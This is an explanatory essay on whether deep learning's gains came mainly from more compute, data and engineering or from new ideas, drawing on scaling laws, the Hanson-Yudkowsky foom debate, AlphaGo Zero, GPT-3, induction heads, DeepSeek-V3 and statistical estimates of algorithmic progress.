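# Whether deep learning's gains came from scaled inputs or from insight into intelligence

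## What the claim says and how progress is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on examples instead of programming rules by hand. Since about 2012 it has produced most of the field's advances, from image recognition to the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Over the same years, developers multiplied the computing power they used for training, gathered far more data, and changed the networks and training methods. Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributed to the improvement. This disagreement is now part of a larger one about what will happen once AI systems do AI research.

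Some people expect an intelligence explosion. They reason, according to the essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and so on. Skeptics reply that AI has improved as ordinary tools do, through more compute, more data and better engineering, with little new understanding of intelligence. For example, in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Update*, the economist Robin Hanson places advanced AI in a line with the tools, machines and firms people built before it.

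### Three claims in one

The skeptical position combines three claims. The accounting claim is that most of the gain in AI capability came from more compute, data and engineering, and little from new ideas about intelligence. The discovery claim is that researchers found better algorithms mostly by compute-heavy trial and error, with little help from theory. The self-improvement claim is that, for these reasons, AI that works on AI will not set off a rapid, self-sustaining rise in capability.

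The accounting claim descends from a well-known argument in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of computation win "by a large margin" because computation keeps getting cheaper. But somebody still has to find those methods, so Sutton's lesson is consistent with new methods having contributed either a lot or a little to deep learning's gains.

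Each of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a mathematician derives a new training rule from first principles and it cuts costs threefold, while spending on compute rises a thousandfold. The accounting claim holds, but the discovery claim fails. The accounting claim could instead fail while the discovery claim holds, if new methods explain most of the gain but their inventors found every one by trial and error over thousands of runs. The self-improvement claim could fail even if the other two hold, because AI systems might do the engineering, the data work and the trial and error themselves, much faster than people. Even if past progress came largely from insight, that would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each insight might be harder to find than the last.

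The answer matters because a tool that improves when its makers spend more on it stops improving when the spending stops growing. A system that finds better ways to think can use them immediately on the chips it already has, including to search for the next improvement. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces Hanson's account of the standard explosion scenario, which starts when a small team with tiny resources applies one big innovation in software architecture to its AI system. Researchers call accelerating progress a software intelligence explosion when it comes from AI improving its own software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The answer also matters to governments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that if better algorithms help mainly at ever larger scale,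 then energy shortages, chip supply or regulation could slow algorithmic progress along with hardware growth.

### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a large calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Text enters the network as numbers that represent short pieces called tokens. Successive layers multiply and add these numbers using the weights, and the last layer produces an answer. A network's architecture is the arrangement of its parts. Two architectures recur in the evidence on language models, the LSTM and the Transformer. The LSTM processes text in order and carries a running memory from one token to the next. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, computes its result at each position directly from all the earlier positions.

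Training is the search for good values of the weights. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes its first stage, pretraining. The weights start out random. The model takes a sequence of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it predicted the real text. Backpropagation then calculates how each weight should change to make the real text more probable, and the optimizer updates the weights accordingly. SGD moves every weight a little in the indicated direction, and Adam also adapts the step size for each weight. Developers repeat the cycle over billions or trillions of tokens.

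*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on the token "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it after seeing the first three words. That is about 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent, 2.3 for 10 percent, and zero for 100 percent. The pretraining loss, which companies also report as log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens of a text that the model did not train on, and lower is better. With logarithms to base 2, as Greene shows, the same quantity is the number of bits per token needed to store the text without loss, so a model that predicts the text better can also compress it more.

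OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers have a variety of methods but design little from scratch, and mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. This partly fits the skeptics' view, since nobody designed the ability to write a proof. But it leaves open whether the predictors improved because developers spent more on them or because developers found better ways to train them.

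Loss is an incomplete measure of progress. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Loss also varies with the test text and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises this as a problem for any comparison between companies. Loss figures are therefore most useful for models tested on the same text. OpenAI scored all 13 of the models that Cotra and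 Denain (2026) analyze in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* on one fixed set drawn from its own code.

### Scaling laws

A language model's loss falls predictably as model size, data and compute increase. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted curves to this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). With that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly a millionfold increase.

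Most later work uses a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines E as the irreducible loss, which scaling cannot remove because even a perfect predictor cannot be sure of the next word in a novel. It describes A/N^a as the error from the model's limited size and B/D^b as the error from limited data. The exponents a and b set how fast those errors shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) by training many models and fitting the curve to the results.

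Training compute, C, is about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when backpropagation computes the corrections. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2×10^20 FLOP.

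A fixed compute budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more data. Minimizing L with 6ND held constant gives a best N that grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and a best D that grows as C^(a/(a+b)). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) explains that N and D should grow in proportion, because a and b are close in the DeepMind fits. The 2020 curves had implied that very large models should be trained on relatively little data, and developers built GPT-3 and other models that way. Ho and colleagues calculate that the corrected split cuts the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest language models. This reduction came from analyzing hundreds of training runs and required no change to the network's architecture, so it is modest evidence for the discovery claim.

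### Comparing methods by the compute they save

Researchers compare better methods with larger training runs by measuring both in compute. If a new method reaches a given loss with 10^21 FLOP and the old one needed 3×10^21, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^21 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3×10^21 FLOP, the amount the old method would need to match it.

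If the developer also raises the compute budget from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP, effective compute reaches 3×10^22, thirty times the starting point. The larger budget contributes a factor of ten and the method a factor of three. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the gain make sense only on a logarithmic scale, where the budget accounts for about two thirds and the method for one third. Tests of the accounting claim often consist of dividing gains in this way.

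The single number can be misleading because a method's gain can vary with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f(C) grows with C, as it does for scale-dependent innovations, a gain measured on small models understates the gain on large ones.

The unit also works for techniques that leave pretraining unchanged, such as prompting a model to reason in steps. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) look for benchmarks on which a smaller model with such a technique beats a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain. They measure task performance, whereas Ho and colleagues measure loss, so the two kinds of estimate may differ.

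Distillation, the practice of training a small model on the outputs of a large one, complicates the idea of effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 guide by Anson Ho, cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its parent model, BERT, for about 3 percent of the training compute. The apparent gain is more than thirtyfold, but this excludes the compute used to train BERT. Ho adds that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not help a developer with the same maximum budget reach higher levels, which an AI that improves itself would need to do.

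### Kinds of improvement and their disputed borders

Five kinds of change recur in the evidence, and the usual measures register them differently.

| Kind of change | Examples | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and spending | More chips, faster chips, longer runs | Higher training compute |
| Data | Filtered web text, synthetic text, tasks for reinforcement learning | Benchmark scores; loss on a fixed text only in part |
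| Engineering | Faster code for the same calculation, ways to split a run across many chips | Time, energy and money; the FLOP count can stay the same |
| Architecture and optimizer | LSTM to Transformer, SGD to Adam | Compute-equivalent gain |
| How a model reasons | Reinforcement learning that teaches long working before an answer | Benchmark scores; pretraining loss hardly at all |

Many estimates divide progress into two sources, compute and "algorithms", with "algorithms" covering everything that compute does not explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge calls that label misleading and proposes adding data as a third term. Millidge believes that better data produced a large fraction of the gains credited to algorithms, but bases this on experience in the field rather than detailed measurement. In the Epoch AI guide, Ho largely accepts the point and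 uses the term "software progress" instead.

Counting data separately does not settle the dispute, because algorithms can produce data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, so an algorithm produced all of its data. The same is true of much synthetic text. In reinforcement learning, practice problems and a method that can learn from them are useless without each other, so no calculation can determine which contributed more to the joint result.

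Engineering advances are almost as hard to measure. FlashAttention, a way of organizing a Transformer's central calculation on a chip, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, and Gundlach and colleagues list it among the advances their measure omits. They also mention changes that save little compute but keep large training runs from breaking down. The omission may be small in practice, because Gundlach finds in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that savings in FLOP track savings in real time well, and that other software gains look minor beside them. By contrast, counting only training compute makes reasoning methods look more efficient than they are, because they use much of their compute later, each time the model works through a long answer.

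Insight is the hardest category to define. One can describe the Transformer, for example, as a discovery about how to represent language, or as a design that suits chips built to do many calculations at once and so makes it practical to spend more on training. Its compute-equivalent gain is the same under both descriptions, so that measure can't be used to choose between them.

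## Historical cases offered for the claim, and the replies

### Many small contributions or a few deep insights

In 1998, before deep learning, Robin Hanson argued that progress in AI had to depend on many little insights that take years to absorb, rather than a few big ones. If half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, he said, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which he said was far from true. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the passage in a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity* (1998), and answered it with new research suggesting that evolution does not proceed only by tiny mutations.

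Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, took the matter up with Hanson again in 2008, on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. ("Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.) Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But the team never became radically productive, and it lost most of its funding a few years later and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, however good the original idea.

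Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, argued the opposite, that intelligence is mostly architecture and architecture is mostly deep insights. The model for such an insight was the Bayes net, a mathematical way to represent which things cause which. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights of that size would be enough. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence was that chimpanzees do no science, even though they have almost the same brain areas as people and evolution had only about five million years to change the design. Hanson attributed the difference to language, which let people accumulate knowledge, and compared a mind to a city. A better-planned New York in the desert would attract few people, because a city's value comes from everything already in it.

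Hanson (2011) also gave an early version of the accounting claim in *Debating Yudkowsky*, arguing that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserves only small credit. The next decade supported Hanson on this point. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 blog post that checks the debate's predictions against later events, cites Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Anyone who believed that would have been surprised that the compute in large training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020. Hanson did worse in judging Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand as logical statements, which Hanson thought was promising but modern language models don't use.

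A commenter on the post objected that the growth of compute does not show which input was scarce. Researchers in 2008 might have invented the Transformer sooner if they had been given today's chips, but they might also have got pretty far on their own hardware if they had been given today's papers. The number of insights is also poor evidence on the discovery claim, since the size of an improvement does not show whether it came from theory or luck.

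### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from the rules alone. *More AI self training victories* (2017) gives the main figures. The program played nearly five million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. It then beat an earlier version, which had learned partly from human games, 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero played the match on four of Google's TPU chips, and its opponent used 48.

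Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. DeepMind discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and got a stronger player. The new design was also simpler than the earlier program's, with one neural network instead of two. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to far surpassing any human, and Yudkowsky attributed the speed to improvements in architecture.

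Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple general tool, like a sorting algorithm or linear regression. Such tools have long beaten people at particular tasks, but together they have not produced anything as broad as a human mind. Hanson considered the program very weak evidence for either side because his view had always allowed for fast progress by narrow tools.

DeepMind's comparisons support Yudkowsky's view that design mattered. Replacing the older convolutional network with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised playing strength by over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 600 points means winning about 97 percent of games.

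But the program needed much more hardware to train than the four chips it used to play. A game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so at 0.4 seconds a move, five million games would take about twelve years if played one after another. To finish in three days, DeepMind had to run about 1,500 games at once. Go also allows unlimited practice, and every game ends with a definite result. Yudkowsky grants that Go is a closed system but replies that people still needed centuries to learn it. Most work outside games offers no such practice, and later language models depend on an enormous amount of human writing. In that respect they look more like what Hanson expected.

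### The Bitter Lesson, case by case

Sutton's essay also presents AlphaGo's success as a victory for computation. It is one of four cases he describes in which researchers first tried to build in human knowledge, and larger-scale search or learning then outperformed their methods.

The first case is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves on special hardware. Researchers who had built programs around human understanding of the game were dismayed and called the method brute force. But Deep Blue also contained a great deal of human knowledge. Its chips scored each position on about 8,000 features, which IBM's team had chosen and tuned with the help of grandmasters.

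Sutton writes that the same thing happened in Go twenty years later, after enormous efforts to avoid search had proved irrelevant or worse. Computers became far faster in those years, but Go programs stayed weak. Nobody could write a good rule for scoring an unfinished position, so searching more positions helped little. That changed around 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing out many random continuations and so let Go programs make good use of more compute.

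Speech recognition followed a similar course. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that each produce sounds with certain probabilities. The statistical methods won, and over the following decades they took over language processing as well. This case supports the accounting claim better than the discovery claim. The procedure for estimating the models' probabilities came from mathematicians, who proved in the late 1960s that each pass through the data never worsens the fit.

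Vision fits the accounting claim best. Researchers had long programmed computers to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed local features. Deep learning replaced these with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every place in an image. Such networks already existed in the 1980s. AlexNet, the convolutional network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, learned from 1.2 million labeled images in about six days on two graphics chips. It got 15.3 percent of test images wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls the use of graphics chips the most important thing about AlexNet. A new idea also helped, a simpler rule for each artificial neuron's output that made training about six times faster in a smaller test.

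Sutton says that in these episodes computing power grew enormously and "a means was found to put it to good use". Somebody had to invent that means each time, and in Go, chips improved while the field still lacked one.

The essay does not endorse scaling up language models, though people often cite it as if it did. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists an interview whose title reports that Sutton thinks large language models are a dead end. That view is consistent with the essay. Language models start from what people have written down, while Sutton ends the essay by calling for systems that can discover as people do, not merely contain what people have discovered.

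### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week. *A Better Lesson* (2019) argues that human ingenuity is still needed but has moved to places Sutton's account leaves out. People designed the convolutional network to recognize an object anywhere in the frame, and a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more compute. People also choose the architecture for each problem, assemble and label the training images, and design special chips. To Brooks, labeling millions of images so that a network learns about color builds in knowledge as much as programming the color rule would.

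Google researchers tested the point about convolution in 2020 with the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and has very little built-in knowledge of how images work. It did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, and slightly better when trained on 300 million. So the human design substituted for a lot of data, as Brooks said, but became unnecessary with enough data, as Sutton would predict.

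Brooks's argument weakens Sutton's essay more than it weakens the accounting claim. Under the accounting claim, progress came from data and engineering as well as compute, and these include careful labeling and clever chips. Of the items on Brooks's list, only architecture could count as an idea about intelligence. Brooks also thought the rising cost of training was unsustainable, but companies went on to spend vastly more in the following years.

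### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion. OpenAI kept the architecture nearly the same, but doubled the length of text the model could take in and, in some layers, limited which earlier positions it could draw on. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took roughly 3×10^23 FLOP. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* estimates that between zero and two concrete insights separate the two models.

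Given a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could often carry out the task on a new case without any change to its weights, which GPT-2 could do only weakly. With examples of three-digit addition in the prompt, GPT-3 answered about 80 percent of new problems correctly, while a smaller version with 13 billion parameters answered fewer than 10 percent correctly. OpenAI had trained eight sizes of the model on the same amount of text, so this gap is good evidence of the effect of size alone.

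The comparison with GPT-2 is harder to interpret because the training data also changed. OpenAI had already tried giving GPT-2 example translations in the prompt, and its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. GPT-3 scored about 39. But OpenAI had filtered most foreign-language pages out of GPT-2's training text, while about 7 percent of the words in GPT-3's were not English. Some of the improvement must come from the added foreign-language text.

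Even so, this is the strongest case for the accounting claim, since OpenAI got a very useful new ability mostly by spending more on a known design. It also counts against an idea that often goes with the claim, that scaling up a tool only makes it better at the same thing. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example is similar. He meant it to show the power of architecture, but by his own description people have nearly the same brain areas as chimpanzees, with some of them larger.

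### Did anyone redesign anything?

A critic of the skeptics can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. OpenAI's researchers did not redesign how the model processes information, but training may have done so. The code that defines a Transformer is short, but the trained network's behavior depends on billions of weights set during training, and these can contain procedures that nobody planned.

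Induction heads are the best-understood example. A Transformer's layers contain attention heads, each of which calculates how much information to copy from each earlier position in the text. If a story mentions "Marta Quill" and later "Marta" again, an induction head makes "Quill" more probable as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which stores at each position the token that came just before it, so the position of "Quill" records that "Marta" preceded it. At the second "Marta", the induction head matches the current token against these records, which leads it to "Quill". The procedure also works on random sequences that never occurred in training, so the network has learned a general rule for continuing repeated patterns.

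Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic examined 34 Transformers in 2022 to see when these heads form. In models with two or more layers, the heads appeared during a short period early in training. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. One-layer models showed no such jump, as expected, because the second step needs the output of the first. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could do both steps, the jump appeared there too. Removing the heads from small models eliminated most of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

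This shows that training can produce a mechanism without a designer. It does not show that greater scale produced induction heads, because two layers are enough to form them and GPT-2 already had them. Something else must explain the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt found a candidate in heads that represent which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. Disabling these heads reduced the models' ability to learn from examples more than disabling induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The models studied were much smaller than GPT-3, so it is plausible but unproven that such heads explain GPT-3's new ability.

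"No redesign" is therefore roughly true of what the researchers did, but not of the systems themselves. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* records nearly the same disagreement, four years before GPT-3. Hanson thought human-level AI would need many different modules, as the brain seems to, so a few innovations could not be enough. The foundation's staff suggested that a small set of learning algorithms could produce the complicated parts by itself. Large language models look much like what the staff described.

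This may not settle the older debate, because the two sides would classify an induction head differently. In the 2011 debate, Hanson said a million little pieces in a mind were mostly "content", but allowed that Yudkowsky might call them architecture. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of architecture included knowledge of how to look for structure, which a mind might hold as a procedure. An induction head is a learned procedure for finding structure, so it fits both Hanson's description of content and Yudkowsky's definition of architecture.

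The distinction changes little for the accounting claim. If bigger training runs produce better internal mechanisms, those mechanisms still came from compute and data. The distinction does more to weaken the comparison with ordinary tools, because a hammer does not develop new parts when it is made bigger.

### Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Two models from 2024 seem to support opposite conclusions. The first, Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July, was deliberately conservative in design, a standard Transformer with 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2. Meta credited the improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the model scored 88.6 percent, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some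 observers inferred that the closed companies had no very powerful secret methods, since Meta had come close to their results with published methods and a similar amount of compute.

Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched Llama's MMLU score and did much better on a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring about 90 percent to Llama's 74. Training it took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

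The published figures suggest that DeepSeek-V3 took fewer chip-hours to train than Llama mostly because it needed less arithmetic, rather than because of the engineering it is often praised for. Llama took about 30.8 million chip-hours and DeepSeek-V3 about 2.8 million, a ratio of eleven. The ratio in FLOP is nearly the same, so each chip did about as much useful arithmetic per hour in both projects. The engineering was still impressive. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and wrote its own software to keep chips busy while they exchanged data, which let it reach that speed with a design that is hard to run efficiently, on chips with slower connections. The reduction in arithmetic came from the sparse design, the data and other training choices, including distillation from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. That distillation probably also explains part of DeepSeek-V3's lead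 in mathematics.

Whether this counts against the accounting claim depends on how one classifies the mixture of experts. Researchers proposed it in 1991 to let networks divide a problem among specialists, which sounds like an idea about intelligence, but DeepSeek used it mainly to save money. The case also provides little evidence of how much DeepSeek spent developing its method, because its chip-hour figure excludes earlier research and test runs.

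### The trouble with choosing cases

A skeptic who cites Llama and a critic who cites DeepSeek are both describing their examples correctly. A well-chosen case can refute a sweeping claim, as GPT-3 does for the claim that new abilities always require new designs, and the Elo gains in AlphaGo Zero do for the claim that design hardly matters. But no number of such cases can show how much of the progress came from compute, because people choose them for being striking. Sutton's four histories all end with a victory for computation. A field where faster chips had brought no breakthrough would not have made his list, which would have excluded Go in 2000.

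Hanson made a similar complaint about the original AlphaGo. *How Different AGI Software* (Hanson, 2016) argues that most software improves through many small steps, and that one impressive program is no reason to think AI is different. Hanson asked for a formal dataset of software projects and innovations that would show whether AI gains are unusually large and general. A reader replied with a little data of this kind from Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The winning program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many others added less. The two biggest changes therefore account for about 40 percent of the gain, which fits neither Hanson's picture of many small steps nor Yudkowsky's picture of a few deep insights.

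## Statistical estimates of how much came from compute

Several groups have compiled large records of published models, listing each model's size, training data, date and test score, and have used them to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute. Using so many models reduces the problem of choosing cases. The estimates bear on the accounting claim but provide almost no evidence about the discovery claim, because a model's date and score do not show how anyone arrived at its design.

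### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

The simplest estimate uses a single target, AlexNet's accuracy. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later networks needed to match it. Their copy of AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of test images. For each later design, they counted the FLOP used in training until it reached the same figure. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 network, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the FLOP per pass, so it matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute. The required compute had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have cut the cost of computation about elevenfold.

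The compute used in the largest training runs rose about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while algorithmic efficiency rose 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiply the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Compute accounts for about 80 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

They think 25 is too low, however, because they measure gains only after somebody has first reached the target. This leaves out AlexNet's own advantage over earlier vision programs. When a new method makes a result feasible for the first time, nobody runs the old method to find out how much compute it would have needed. They suggest that an earlier game-playing network could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute to reach AlphaGo's level. If unmeasured gains multiplied the 25 by another 100, which they consider possible, compute's share would fall to about 62 percent.

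Estimates also depend on the accuracy target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7months, while the compute needed for 88 percent accuracy on the same images halved in less than one month. Older methods can soon reach an easy target with more compute, but they might never reach a hard one, in which case the measured gain from better algorithms can be arbitrarily large.

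### A scaling law with a term for time

Researchers can avoid choosing a target by fitting one formula to all the models at once. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for 124 image classifiers, and Ho and colleagues did it for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues began with the Chinchilla law, which predicts loss from the number of parameters N and training tokens D. They dropped the irreducible loss E, which their data could not pin down, and let the errors from limited size and limited data also shrink with the calendar:

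L = (A/N^a) × e^(−p(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q(Y − Y0))

Y is the model's publication date and Y0 is a reference year. The new constants p and q set how fast the two errors fall each year when model size and data stay the same.

Ho and colleagues collected N, D, the date and the loss for each model, with losses measured on three standard test texts, two of them from Wikipedia. They then used a computer to find the constants that best reproduced all the losses together. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. The version they chose explained about 91 percent of the variation in those losses.

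A year of progress multiplies the data error by e^(−q), which has the same effect as multiplying the data, D, by e^(q/b). By the same reasoning, it also has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters, N, by e^(p/a). Training compute is about 6ND, so the yearly rates q/b and p/a add up to the rate for compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss was found to halve every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho's later guide for Epoch AI, which uses updated data, puts the reduction at about threefold a year, with a much wider interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

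This procedure doesn't measure particular inventions, so better-chosen data counts as "algorithmic progress" too. The formula also assumes that progress was steady and benefited small and large models equally.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain near 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues argue from experiments that much of the gain the formula attributes to time may come from growing compute budgets.

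Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution by adding a separate factor for the 103 Transformers in their data. They found a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46, which is roughly a fifth of the nine-year total on a logarithmic scale. If the estimate is right, the design was worth nearly two years of algorithmic progress, which is a lot for a single idea but far less than the growth in compute.

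### Dividing the credit

Logarithmic shares work when each improvement multiplies effective compute by a fixed factor. Dividing a gain in accuracy or a reduction in loss among several improvements is harder, because the benefit of each depends on which others are already in place. Suppose a program solves 100 problems. A larger budget triples that number and a better method doubles it, so the program solves 600 with both. The budget accounts for 200 of the 500 added problems if it comes first, but 400 if it comes after the method.

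The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages each contributor's credit over all possible orders. In the example, the budget gets credit for 300 of the 500 additional problems and the method for 200. Erdil and Besiroglu used it to compare pairs of image classifiers, with compute, data and algorithms as the three contributors, which gives six orders to average. Algorithms received between 25 and 70 percent of the credit and compute between 30 and 55 percent. Algorithms' share was highest for the early improvements on AlexNet and fell later.

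The split is more lopsided for language models, where Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the gains to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The lowest shares for algorithms are partly a product of the formula, which assumes the same amount of algorithmic progress every year, so two models a year apart can never differ much in algorithms. For example, algorithms account for only about 5 percent of the estimated gains between a Transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 in 2019.

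Shapley values are a fair rule for sharing credit, but they are a convention. They average over the orders in which the improvements could have been made, and one of those orders gives a 2012 network the 2021 budget with no change in design. Nobody has tried this, and it might not have worked. If a new architecture makes a large budget useful, the gain comes from the combination, and the rule simply splits it between the two. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the Transformer's true contribution may include some of the gains they attribute to scale.

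Even if algorithms accounted for a large share of AI's gains, that would not make AI unusual. Ho and colleagues describe a test of programs for SAT, a standard type of logic problem, in which solvers from 2019 running on machines from 1999 did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s running on machines from 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu report that hardware mattered about twice as much as software in computer chess. Better methods have therefore contributed a good deal to ordinary software, and a skeptic who compares AI with ordinary tools should expect the same of AI.

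### A regression on 809 language models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the strongest recent support for the accounting claim. It examines whether leading companies have private methods that get more out of the same budget. The researchers collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, mostly from a public leaderboard for open models, and calculated each model's training compute as 6ND.

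Their measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. Scores flatten out near 0 and 100 percent, so the authors convert each score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). A score of 50 percent is 0 in log-odds, 73 percent is about 1 and 88 percent is about 2. They then fit this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

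C is training compute, so ten times more compute adds 0.79. The period term, called shared algorithmic progress in the paper, is a shift common to all models released in the same part of the two and a half years. The developer term, or "secret sauce", is an advantage common to all of one company's models. The residual is what is specific to one model.

Dividing any of these shifts by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. Shared progress between the first and last periods was 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a typical model from late 2024 or early 2025.

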